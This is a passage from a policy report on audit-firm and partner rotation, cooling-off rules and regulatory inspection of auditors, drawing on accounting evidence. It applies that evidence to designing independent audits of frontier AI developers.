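Only firm rotation sets a date after which the audit firm can expect no more audit profit from the client. In the earlier example, an auditor with no limit on its tenure stood to lose $1.36m by upsetting a developer. With the same yearly quasi-rent and a ten-year limit, it would stand to lose about $0.79m after its first audit, $0.52m after its fifth and nothing after its tenth. The financial pressure would therefore be weakest in the last year, when the auditor is most familiar with the client. The outgoing firm would also know that a rival was about to examine the same client. But it might move its best staff to clients it could keep.

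Re-tendering could have the opposite effect, because an audit firm has the most reason to please its client in the year before it must bid again for the work.

### Where companies have had to change firms

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. A firm serves a three-year term, which the client can renew twice, so it must leave after nine years. Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, examined fees and working hours around each change. Outgoing firms worked as hard as usual in their last year but charged 7% more than normal. Incoming firms charged 16% less than normal and worked 17% more hours, so they earned about 28% less per hour. Their later fees more than made up for the discount. The quality of clients' reported profits was lower in the first three years after a change than in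 later years. The researchers concluded that the Italian evidence did not support compulsory rotation.

Another Italian study, by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, compared the three terms. Zanella reports in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* that auditors were more conservative in the third term than in the first two, that is, stricter about letting clients record good news early. The third term is the only one after which the client cannot rehire the firm.

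Both studies found better audits late in the relationship, but they explain this differently. If auditors improved because they had learned about the client, the nine-year limit meant losing that knowledge. If they improved because they could no longer be rehired, the limit itself caused the improvement. The comparison of terms somewhat supports the second explanation, because auditors in their second term had already had three years to learn. Neither study shows how Italian auditors would have behaved with no limit, since every listed company had one.

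South Korea required firm rotation from 2006 to 2010. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014), in *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality*, found that unexplained accruals at companies that had to switch did not differ significantly from those in earlier long relationships or at companies that switched by choice. Companies that had to switch paid higher fees than before the rule, but fees and audit hours also rose at companies that did not have to, so the cost of switching is hard to isolate. Choi, Lim and Mali (2017), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Big4 Effect on Audit Quality*, concluded that the policy did not have the desired effect, partly because longer tenure went with better audits in their data. That comparison may suffer from the selection problem described earlier, in which stable companies keep their auditors.

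The largest experiment in audit firm rotation is a rule the European Union adopted in 2014. A listed company, bank or insurer must replace its audit firm after ten years, and neither that firm nor its EU affiliates may return for four years. Member states may set a shorter limit. They may also allow up to 20 years if the company holds a public tender after the first ten, or 24 if it then appoints two firms that sign a joint report. In exceptional cases a regulator can add two more years.

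Two details of the European rule close loopholes. The ten years include time served by any firm the auditor has since bought or merged with. A break of less than four years also does not restart the count, according to guidelines from CEAOB, the committee of EU audit supervisors. AI auditing will need similar provisions, because small evaluators may merge or sell themselves to larger firms before they reach any limit.

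The best evidence on whether a new audit firm examines different things comes from "key audit matters", the topics that an auditor's report names as the most significant in that year's audit. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, studied 1,542 companies in 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022. About 19% of the topics were new in years with no change of firm or partner. A change of firm raised that share by 18 percentage points, while a change of partner within the same firm raised it by only 3. Most changes of firm were from one of the four largest accounting firms to another, so even firms with similar methods chose different topics.

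This is evidence that new firms took a fresh look, but not necessarily that they did a better audit. The total number of topics hardly rose because new firms also dropped more of their predecessors' topics, some of which may still have deserved attention. The effect also appeared only in the year of the change.

Research on the accounts themselves is less favorable to firm rotation. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio studied Italy after it added partner rotation to its older firm rotation rule in 2006. Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, reports that changing the partner seemed to improve both the accounts and investors' opinion of them, and that changing the firm brought no further benefit. She adds that a new partner might help only because firms also have to rotate.

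European lawmakers also hoped that rotation would open the market to more firms. Thomadakis reports in *A decade of EU audit reform* that the number of auditors and audit firms has instead fallen significantly, and that a few large firms still dominate. Rotation has not prevented this decline, though it may not have caused it. A review by ICAS, a professional body for accountants, found that rotation may make auditors look more independent, but that the evidence on whether it makes them more independent is inconclusive.

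### Why the United States refused firm rotation

In August 2011, the PCAOB asked for comments on whether mandatory firm rotation would make auditors more objective and better able to resist pressure from managers. It received more than 700 comments, and over 90% opposed the idea, according to Representative Robert Hurt in the Congressional Record (2013). Hurt sponsored a bill to forbid the PCAOB from requiring rotation, and the House passed it by 321 votes to 62 on 8 July 2013, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Bill prohibiting mandatory audit firm rotation passes U.S. House* (2013). The bill never became law, but the PCAOB did not adopt mandatory rotation. Congress had already ruled out mandatory rotation for newly listed smaller companies in 2012.

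Supporters of the bill made several arguments in the House debate. Hurt cited a study by Congress's audit office, which found that a new auditor's first year would cost over 20% more than later years. Representative Maxine Waters expected "at least a few years of less than ideal audits" while each new firm learned the business. Representative Gregory Meeks, the bill's other sponsor, said companies often had only one or two credible alternatives to their present firm, or none. He also argued that American law already required a form of rotation, because audit firms had to replace the partner in charge.

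The accounting profession lobbied for the bill and stood to gain from it, since rotation would have taken long-standing clients away from established firms. The arguments for the bill could still be right, and they apply more strongly to AI, where there are fewer auditors to choose from and a new one has more to learn. In the earlier example, the first audit of an AI developer cost 50% more than a later one.

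### Changing the partner and keeping the firm

In the United States, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both step down after five years and stay away from that client for another five. Before 2002, lead partners could stay for seven years and return after two.

*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, is the largest study of the American rule. It uses confidential data that the PCAOB collects from audit firms, covering about 3,300 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014. The data include 2,385 compulsory changes of partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020). On average, audit quality did not fall as partners approached the five-year limit, and there was little sign that it improved when a new partner took over. Clients announced more corrections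 to past accounts in the two years after a change, but they were no less likely to make new errors.

An earlier version of the study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), included inspectors' findings among its measures of quality, as well as accruals and corrected accounts. Its tests were precise enough to detect small changes in accruals. The one hint of decline came when the researchers counted only the serious faults that firms found in their own audits. The probability of such a fault rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each year of a partner's tenure, but this could be due to chance.

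In a new partner's first year, the audit team worked more hours and the client paid less. Over the next four years, hours fell and fees rose, so the last audits were the most profitable. At large clients, the next partner often shadowed the old one before taking over. Gipper and colleagues interpret these patterns as firms spending money to keep the change of partner from harming the audit.

A five-year limit may be short enough to prevent capture, or American inspections and lawsuits may keep partners careful anyway. We can't tell which is true from the data, because no partner was allowed to stay longer than five years. In Australia, where no limit applied, Carey and Simnett found that long-serving partners gave fewer warnings about struggling clients, which is a reason to keep some limit.

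Changing the partner also leaves most of the audit unchanged. The typical lead partner worked 293 hours on an audit, less than 5% of the total, and the successor inherited the rest of the team, its files and its plan. An FDA investigator does much of an inspection in person, which may be why a change of investigator seemed to matter more at medical device plants. AI audit teams will probably be small, with a leader who does much of the work, so partner rotation could achieve more in AI than it has in American accounting. But rotation would be hard to sustain at an evaluator with 20 staff, most of whom may already have worked on the same developer. The EU rule also requires firms to rotate other senior staff, one person at a time.

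About 38% of the partner changes in the American data came before the five-year limit. When the firm gave no ordinary reason for an early change, such as retirement or promotion, the client was more likely to have had to correct its accounts for the year before the change, and inspectors were more likely to have found faults in that year's audit. Firms therefore seem to remove some partners after poor work. An AI regulator should ask for the reason whenever a lead auditor leaves early, because a developer could also press a firm to remove an auditor it found too strict.

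### Auditors who take jobs with clients

Even when audit firms rotate, an auditor who hopes to work for a client has a reason to please it. American law therefore requires a cooling-off period. An accounting firm may not audit a listed company whose chief executive, chief financial officer or chief accountant worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. This gives both the firm and the company a reason to delay such a hire.

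Studies of accountants who joined their audit clients before this rule disagree about how much harm these moves did. In *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (2004), Menon and Williams found larger unexplained accruals at companies that had a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director. Lennox's *Audit Quality and Executive Officers' Affiliations with CPA Firms* (2005) found that companies whose executives had ties to the audit firm received clean opinions more often. But in *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (2005), Geiger, North and O'Connell found little sign of manipulated earnings at companies that had hired a financial executive from their auditor.

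Credit ratings provide a closer test of whether the hope of a job changes someone's judgement, because several agencies rate the same company at the same time. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Before the move, the analysts' ratings of their future employer became more favorable relative to those of other agencies, which a change in the company's fortunes would not explain.

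People already move between AI developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Miles Brundage worked there before founding AVERI. Neither move is evidence of bias, and former employees may be better at noticing what a company leaves out. Moves in the other direction create more risk during an audit, because the auditor may be writing about a future employer. As described earlier, California dropped a 12-month wait from AB 1405 before the bill became law.

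Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods both for auditors who go to work for a developer and for developers' employees who become auditors. The rule would have to be narrow because the field has so few employers. If one firm audited all six developers in the White House accord, banning its staff from joining any client would shut them out of most of the leading laboratories. If the ban applied only to developers a person had personally audited, someone who had worked on one developer's audit could still join the other five. Similarly, a former OpenAI employee could audit Google at once but would have to wait before auditing OpenAI. Auditors could also be required to report any job talks with a client as soon as they begin. Their firm would then take them off the audit and have someone else check their recent work.

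### Limits in law

| Law | Limit for the firm | Limit for the lead auditor |
|---|---|---|
| United States, listed companies | None | 5 years, then 5 years away |
| EU, listed companies, banks and insurers | 10 years, or up to 24 with extensions, then 4 years away | 7 years, then 3 years away |
| EU Digital Services Act | 10 consecutive years | None |
| EU medical device rules | None | 3 consecutive years, as a general rule |

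None of the AI measures of 2026 appears to limit an auditor's tenure as the rules in this table do. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* and DLA Piper (2026) mention no limit in their summaries of the Illinois act's rules for auditors, and the provisions of California's AB 1405 and the FRONTIER Act described earlier don't include one either. California's criteria for IVOs could still set a limit, as could the Commerce Department's independence standards if the federal bill passes. Lawmakers have some time, because a ten-year limit on the Illinois audits would not force any auditor out until after the 2037 audit.

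The Digital Services Act is the closest European precedent for AI audits. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they meet their duties under the act, such as assessing the risks their services pose. Besides the ten-year limit, the act disqualifies a firm that has sold the platform related services in the 12 months before the audit, and bars the auditor from selling it any for 12 months afterwards. The first audits covered the year from August 2023, so the ten-year limit cannot force a platform to change auditors before 2033, and there is no evidence yet of its effects.

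Under the medical device rules, by contrast, manufacturers choose and pay a private certification body, which audits them at least once a year and may stay indefinitely. After three consecutive years, however, the lead auditor may normally neither lead nor attend that manufacturer's audits. The body keeps its technical knowledge but replaces the person most likely to grow too familiar with the manufacturer. For AI, a three-year limit would take effect at about the point when, according to the earlier forecast, the harm from familiarity starts to outweigh the benefit of further learning.

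### Rotating among very few firms

Under firm rotation, the number of qualified audit firms a developer needs depends on how long each may stay and how long it must then wait before returning. If the limit is L years and the exclusion is E years, the developer needs at least 1 + E/L firms, rounded up. Under the EU's ten-year limit and four-year exclusion, it needs two. With the same exclusion, it needs three firms if the limit is three years and five if the limit is one year.

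In practice a developer would need more than two qualified firms to choose from, because some would be ineligible. For example, an evaluator that sells the developer monitoring software could not take over the audit. If only two eligible firms remained, they would alternate as the developer's auditor. Each would know that the other would soon check its work, so neither would gain much by exposing the other's mistakes.

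Under the Illinois timetable, a uniform limit would also make all the developers that start in 2028 change auditors at once. With three auditors and five developers, the firms might exchange clients, and every audit in the country that year would be done by a firm new to the developer. A regulator could avoid this by giving some developers a shorter first term, so that no more than one or two change auditors in any year.

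A new firm also has to learn what the old one knew. The table below gives the average chance that an audit reports a serious problem if a new firm takes over at the end of each term. It uses the earlier forecast, with the share of findings an auditor reports shrinking by 3% a year. In the last two columns, the new firm starts with half the knowledge of a long-serving auditor.

| Length of term | Stable systems | Half of systems replaced each year | Stable, with handover | Half replaced, with handover |
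|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 5 years | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 10 years | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 20 years | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

Twenty years is the worst choice in every column except the first, where three years is slightly worse. Between five and ten years, the length of the term makes little difference. A good handover matters more when terms are short, adding about 0.11 to the average for a three-year term at a stable developer. These figures leave out the money at stake and the cost of each change, which was $1.5m in the earlier example. At that price, changing firms every five years instead of every ten would add $0.15m a year.

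The EU requires an outgoing auditor to let its successor see the detailed reports it gave the client's audit committee and the information it sent to regulators. Illinois requires developers to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years, according to DLA Piper. A new auditor could ask for those reports under its right to reasonably necessary materials. It would learn more from the old firm's working papers, which might record requests the developer refused and suspicions the old auditor could not confirm. Reading the old files too early could bias the new team, so it should write its own list of risks before opening them.

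### Audits that take several years

Short terms could also prevent the most thorough audits. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give. AAL-1 describes the best current audits, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor has more access to non-public information and examines the company more broadly. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the developer that would materially affect the audit's conclusions. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

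The highest assurance levels would need engagements of several years. To rule out deception, an auditor must compare what the developer says with records collected over a long period, and a firm limited to three years might have to leave just as the comparison became useful. Brundage and colleagues also want automated monitoring to continue between the main audits, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. An auditor that monitors a developer all year could become familiar with it faster than one that visits annually.

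A nonrenewable term of five or six years, with early dismissal only for misconduct, would ease this conflict. The auditor would have time to learn, and the developer could neither threaten to replace it nor reward it with another term. Under the Illinois act, the developer can do both because it hires its auditor every year. A fixed term would also make it harder to remove a firm that proved incompetent, so somebody other than the developer would have to judge its work.

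Joint audits could preserve knowledge as well. If two firms audited a developer together and one of them left every three years, each would serve for six years, and a new firm would always work beside one that already knew the developer. This would cost more than a single audit and would need at least three qualified firms.

### When the new firm uses the same AI model

Auditors will probably use AI models to read internal records, search logs and test other models. If the old and new firms use the same model, changing firms may bring less fresh scrutiny than it appears to, because the model may overlook the same evidence both times.

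A standard formula for correlated errors shows how much this could matter. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use it for an AI system and the AI auditor that checks it, but it applies equally to two successive auditors. Let p₁ be the chance that the old firm misses a problem and p₂ the chance that the new firm does. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and, for firms that miss equally often, 1 if they always miss the same problems. Then

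chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each firm misses 40% of serious problems.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that both firms miss a problem | Share of the old firm's misses that the new firm finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 6% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

The new firm is as good as the old one in every row. But at a correlation of 0.9, it finds only 6% of what the old one missed, so the developer gains almost nothing by changing auditors.

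Nobody has measured this correlation for AI safety audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges carried only about as much information as two independent ones, even though they came from seven model families. Their formula for panels puts the average correlation at roughly 0.44. If successive auditors were as correlated as those judges, the new firm would find about 34% of the old firm's misses instead of 60%. Judging text is a different task from auditing a company, so the figure is only a rough guide.

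Human auditors make correlated mistakes too, because some problems are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. When auditors share an AI model, their mistakes overlap more. The overlap could be greater still if the audited developer built the model, since it might have the same blind spots as the systems it was checking.

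A rotation rule could require the new firm to use an AI model from a different company than the previous firm did, or to have people repeat the most important checks without AI. Each audit report would also need to name the models the auditor used, so that a regulator could tell whether the new firm used different ones. A firm that stays can get some of the same benefit by repeating its old checks with another company's model, which costs far less than replacing the whole team.

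## Inspecting the auditors' work

A new audit firm can correct its predecessor's mistakes only after the predecessor has left, whereas an inspector can check a firm's work every year while the firm keeps its clients. The PCAOB has inspected the auditors of American listed companies in this way since 2003. Before that, accounting firms mostly reviewed one another.

### How a PCAOB inspection works

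The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and otherwise at least once every three years. The firm has no say in which audits the inspectors read. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, inspectors pick most audits because the client's accounts seem more likely than others to contain a serious error. They pick the rest at random so that the firm cannot predict which ones they will read.

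Inspectors begin after the firm has signed its opinion. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, they choose parts of each audit, usually the most complex or risky, read the working papers for those parts and interview the people who did the work. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm. If they still suspect one, they send a written comment form, and the firm may reply before the PCAOB decides what to include in its report.

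Part I.A of the report lists the most serious deficiencies, in which the firm signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The client's accounts may still have been correct, but inspectors often cannot tell, because they see the auditor's files and the client's public filings but have no direct access to the client's books or managers. Part I.B covers other breaches of auditing standards, and Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the independence rules.

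The PCAOB publishes these parts, identifying each client only by a letter and usually its industry. Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality control, such as how it supervises staff or decides partners' pay. Part II stays private if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. On 1 September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) published criticisms from Part II of two old reports because the problems had not been fixed to its satisfaction in that time. The comment forms and the firm's replies stay private, so outsiders cannot see which findings the inspectors dropped.

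### What the deficiency rates measure

The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A finding. The "Big Four" are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which audit companies worth about 80% of the American stock market.

| Year of inspection | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
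| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

*Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (Ho, 2025) gives the figures for all firms up to 2023, and *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025) gives the Big Four's figures for the same years. The figures for the last two years come from *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026), which also reports that inspectors reviewed parts of 780 audits at 143 firms in 2025.

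The 23% figure for 2025 comes from inspected audits and can't be generalized to all audits that year. Inspectors choose audits they expect to have problems, so those audits are probably worse than average. But inspectors read only parts of each audit and may miss deficiencies elsewhere in it.

Deficiency rates are also hard to compare between years, because the PCAOB changes how it selects audits. The *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021), from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, reports that at the annually inspected firms, inspectors chose 85% of the audits they reviewed based on risk in 2018, but only 71% in 2019. Suppose 30% of the audits chosen for risk and 10% of the others are deficient. The change in selection alone would cut the rate from 27% to about 24%, even if no auditor improved. The PCAOB also inspects a different mix of smaller firms each year.

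A deficient audit has seldom approved false accounts. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) shows that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 at the six largest firms led a company to correct its accounts. But an auditor that checks too little may be right only because its client made no serious error that year. Likewise, an AI auditor that approved a developer's release process without reading the release records would have done a bad audit even if the developer had followed every rule.

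### Whether inspection improves audits

Audit firms usually do better once inspectors have visited them. Tysiac reported in the Journal of Accountancy that 55% of one group of firms had at least one significant deficiency in their first inspection, and 36% in their second. This could mean that the firms became better auditors, or just that they learned what inspectors look for. Researchers have therefore compared similar auditors that differed in whether, or when, the PCAOB could inspect them.

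*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. They all worked under the same American rules, but the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, could inspect only some of them because some governments, including China's, refused to admit its inspectors. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began. Auditors open to inspection improved even when inspectors had not yet visited them, so the prospect of a visit seems to matter.

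In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett studied American companies, which came under the new inspection regime at different times depending on who audited them and when their financial year ended. After a company's auditor came under the regime, investors reacted more strongly to unexpected news in the company's earnings. This suggests that they trusted the figures more, but it does not prove that the audits had improved, because investors might trust an inspected auditor more even if it works no harder than before.

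DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, examined how audit firms responded to inspectors' criticism, comparing each firm with itself over time and with other firms in the same year. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to fail more clients' controls. It did so particularly at companies whose controls deserved to fail because their accounts contained errors at the time. Its fees also rose, probably because it was doing more work.

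*The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (Aobdia 2018) used confidential PCAOB data on individual audits and found that, in several situations, firms and their clients moved towards the amount of auditing needed to avoid a Part I.A finding. An inspector's threshold can therefore improve poor audits, but it can also become the standard everyone aims for. If inspectors of AI audits penalised missing paperwork more reliably than shallow testing, auditors would probably spend their time on paperwork.

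Companies do not always reward auditors that do well in inspections. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), Lennox and Pittman found that American clients did not respond to what PCAOB reports revealed when choosing auditors, although they had responded to earlier peer reviews, which published an opinion on a firm's quality control. In *Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share* (2017), Aobdia and Shroff found that foreign auditors open to PCAOB inspection gained 4% to 6% in market share over those that were not. AI developers may care less about an auditor's reputation, so an AI inspector would need some power over who may sell audits.

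### How inspection can fail

Inspectors can lose their independence too. In 2015, KPMG hired a PCAOB official who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. The firm received more lists over the next two years, and senior staff used one to have selected audits reviewed again before inspectors saw the files. Prosecutors said a PCAOB employee who passed on lists hoped for a job at KPMG. The scheme ended in 2017, after a KPMG partner reported being warned of an inspection.

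Advance notice defeats the purpose of inspecting a sample. Suppose 25% of a firm's audits are deficient, and the firm gets a leaked list of the audits to be inspected and repairs half of the deficient ones on it. Inspectors then find a deficiency rate of 12.5%, while the firm's other audits are as bad as before. Inspectors of AI auditors should announce which audits they have chosen only after the auditor has handed over a locked copy of its files.

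Politicians can also weaken an inspector. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill to eliminate the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The board's chair was forced out that July, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, recounts these events in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) and suspects that the new leadership has softened inspections of the largest firms.

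The Big Four's deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8%, too large a drop to be plausibly due to chance. Kramer puts the odds at about 1 in 14,000. EY's rate fell furthest, from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The PCAOB's new chair and his chief of staff used to work at EY, as did the SEC official who can rule on firms' appeals. Kramer could not establish whether they had stepped aside from decisions about EY. The PCAOB also finished EY's report two months after the first of the four firms' reports, possibly because EY had contested some findings.

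There is also an innocent explanation. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that EY attributed the result directly to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Preliminary results had already shown an improvement in 2025, before the present chair took office in February 2026. But in the PCAOB's own 2025 inspections, the deficiency rate for foreign members of the big accounting networks rose slightly, from 24% to 26%. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that audit regulators around the world also recorded a small increase in findings that year.

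Kramer admits the suspicion is speculative, and outsiders cannot settle the question while the draft reports remain secret. An AI inspector could avoid this problem by publishing how many findings its staff proposed, how many its board removed and why. It could do so without naming the developers or revealing their secrets.

The PCAOB has survived, but its methods are changing. Its 2027 budget is $350 million (Umesh, November 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), down from about $400 million in 2025. The board is closing its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It is also considering whether to inspect fewer individual audits and instead grade firms' overall quality control (Bramwell, *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council*).

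A new quality control standard for audit firms takes effect on 15 December 2026. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports a proposal to drop the standard's requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. If the board adopts both changes, it will rely more on firms' internal systems while fewer outsiders examine them.

### Who can stop an AI auditor from working

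No AI auditor yet faces anything like a PCAOB inspection. The laws and the federal bill differ on what an auditor needs before starting work and how it could lose the right to continue.

| Measure | What an auditor needs | How it could lose the right to audit |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Relevant competence and experience, but no licence or registration | No disciplinary body exists |
| California AB 1405 | A place on the state register, from 2029 | The public can report misconduct to the state |
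| California SB 813 | State designation, if it wants to be an IVO | Depends on criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Relevant competence, but no licence | No licence to withdraw |
| FRONTIER Act, six-monthly assessment | A federal licence | The Commerce Department can withdraw the licence |

In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue that the Illinois act requires an audit from a profession that does not yet exist. They founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from such a profession, but they are right that it is missing. If an Illinois auditor did careless work for one developer, no professional board could stop it from auditing another the next year.

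According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the White House accord does not define who may assess developers, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, whose company sells AI assessments, wants independent reviews of assessors' work.

A register shows the public who is allowed to audit, but little about how well they do it. CAalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026) reports that 863 of the PCAOB's 1,444 registered firms performed no audits of the kinds the board oversees. In November 2026, the board carried out its largest-ever mass revocation of registrations, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026). California's register could also fill with firms that have never audited a frontier developer.

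A register is more useful if it gives an inspector something to check. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) analyzes an early version of a California bill that would have required auditors to file a description of their procedures, detailed enough for a third party to judge whether they followed good practice, and to keep the evidence behind their results for ten years. That version let auditors show confidential material to state regulators and to organizations that review audit quality, and it protected auditors' employees who reported misconduct. But it did not require anyone to inspect a finished audit. Lawmakers later changed parts of the bill, so the final rules may give an inspector less to check.

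A federal licence would be stronger, but the government may hesitate to withdraw it. If only three firms can audit frontier developers, closing one leaves developers with two to choose from, and the closed firm's clients may have no auditor for months. The regulator therefore needs smaller steps that it can credibly take, such as barring a firm from accepting new clients, requiring a second signature on its reports or removing the lead auditor. If the regulator did withdraw the licence, it could let the firm finish current work under supervision and require the firm to pass its files to the next auditor.

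### A PCAOB for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It could discipline auditors by revoking their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors' quality. Accreditation could have several levels, with separate endorsements for specialties, so a firm might qualify to check a developer's cybersecurity but not its tests for biological risk.

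Such a body would have few audits to inspect. If six developers were each audited once a year, it could read all six reports instead of a sample. It could still surprise auditors by choosing at random which part of each audit to examine closely. A yearly deficiency rate would be a poor measure of audit quality, because even if each audit had a 20% chance of being deficient, all six would be sound in about a quarter of years. The body should publish what it found in each audit instead of a percentage.

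A body that inspects AI audits would also be expensive for its size. The PCAOB's 2027 budget is about $450,000 for each of the 780 audits it inspected in 2025, although the money also pays for writing standards and disciplining firms. A body with only six audits to inspect would have similar fixed costs to spread over them. The PCAOB collects its money from listed companies and brokers, but the SEC approves its budget every year, which gives politicians a way to weaken it. A levy on AI developers at a rate fixed in law would be harder to cut quietly.

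### Inspecting without agreed standards

Business groups object that it is too early for AI audit rules. David London of the software industry group BSA told MLex (2026) that AI standards are still developing and that California should build on that work instead of creating a separate regime. Without agreed standards, an inspector could not fairly punish an auditor for using the wrong test of a model's abilities.

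An inspector could still ask whether the auditor's evidence supported its conclusion, the question behind a PCAOB Part I.A finding. Suppose an auditor concluded that a developer had completed every safety test before release. The inspector would look for the test results, their dates, and signs that the auditor had checked them against the developer's original logs. If the auditor had relied on a manager's summary instead, the audit would be deficient regardless of which test the developer had used.

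An inspector could make several other checks without deciding how safe a model should be:

- Compare the work the auditor did with the plan it wrote at the start, and ask for the reason behind each change.
- Compare successive drafts of the report, and look for new evidence wherever a criticism became milder after the developer commented.
- Read the auditor's requests for access, and check that the report discloses every refusal that limited the work.
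- Give the files to a second expert without the conclusion, and see whether that expert would reach a similar one.
- Examine how the firm pays and promotes its lead auditors, especially whether keeping a client counts in their favor.

These checks would reveal unsupported conclusions and unexplained retreats, but an auditor could pass them all by documenting a weak test well. They also depend on the auditor's files. If the developer concealed a failed test, or the auditor never looked for one, the files may not show it. An inspector would have to examine the developer itself to find out.

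### Re-audits

In a re-audit, a second auditor examines the same matter with the same access so that an inspector can judge the first auditor's work. The back-checks in Gujarat did this for pollution readings. An AI re-audit would be harder because the developer may have changed its model or records by the time the second team arrives. The developer would have to keep copies of the relevant models, logs and documents from the time of the first audit.

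The inspector would choose the subject after the first auditor had signed its report and submitted its files. A second team would work without seeing the report or the files. The inspector would then compare the two sets of findings and ask both teams to explain any differences. The first auditor would not always be at fault, because the second team might have misunderstood the evidence or made a different but reasonable judgement.

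Suppose the first auditor reported six serious problems and the second reported eight, with four appearing in both reports. The first auditor reported four of the second's eight, so its chance of reporting a problem is about 50%. If so, the six problems it reported are about half of the total, which would be about 12. The two auditors found ten between them, so they both missed about two.

The first auditor's files can then help to show whether it failed to find problems or failed to report them. The second auditor found eight problems, four of which were missing from the first report. If the files show that the first auditor had noticed three of those four, it found seven of the eight but reported only four, which would suggest that it was reluctant to report problems. If the files mention none of the four, it probably did not look hard enough, although it may also have avoided writing down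 what it saw. An inspector would want several re-audits before drawing a firm conclusion from such small numbers.

The estimate is too generous if both auditors tend to miss the same problems. In the earlier example, two firms each missed 40% of problems, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. The first auditor would have reported 80% of what the second found, so an inspector that assumed their mistakes were unrelated would conclude that the first auditor found 80% of all problems, when it actually found 60%. The second auditor should therefore use different methods from the first and, where possible, a different company's AI model.

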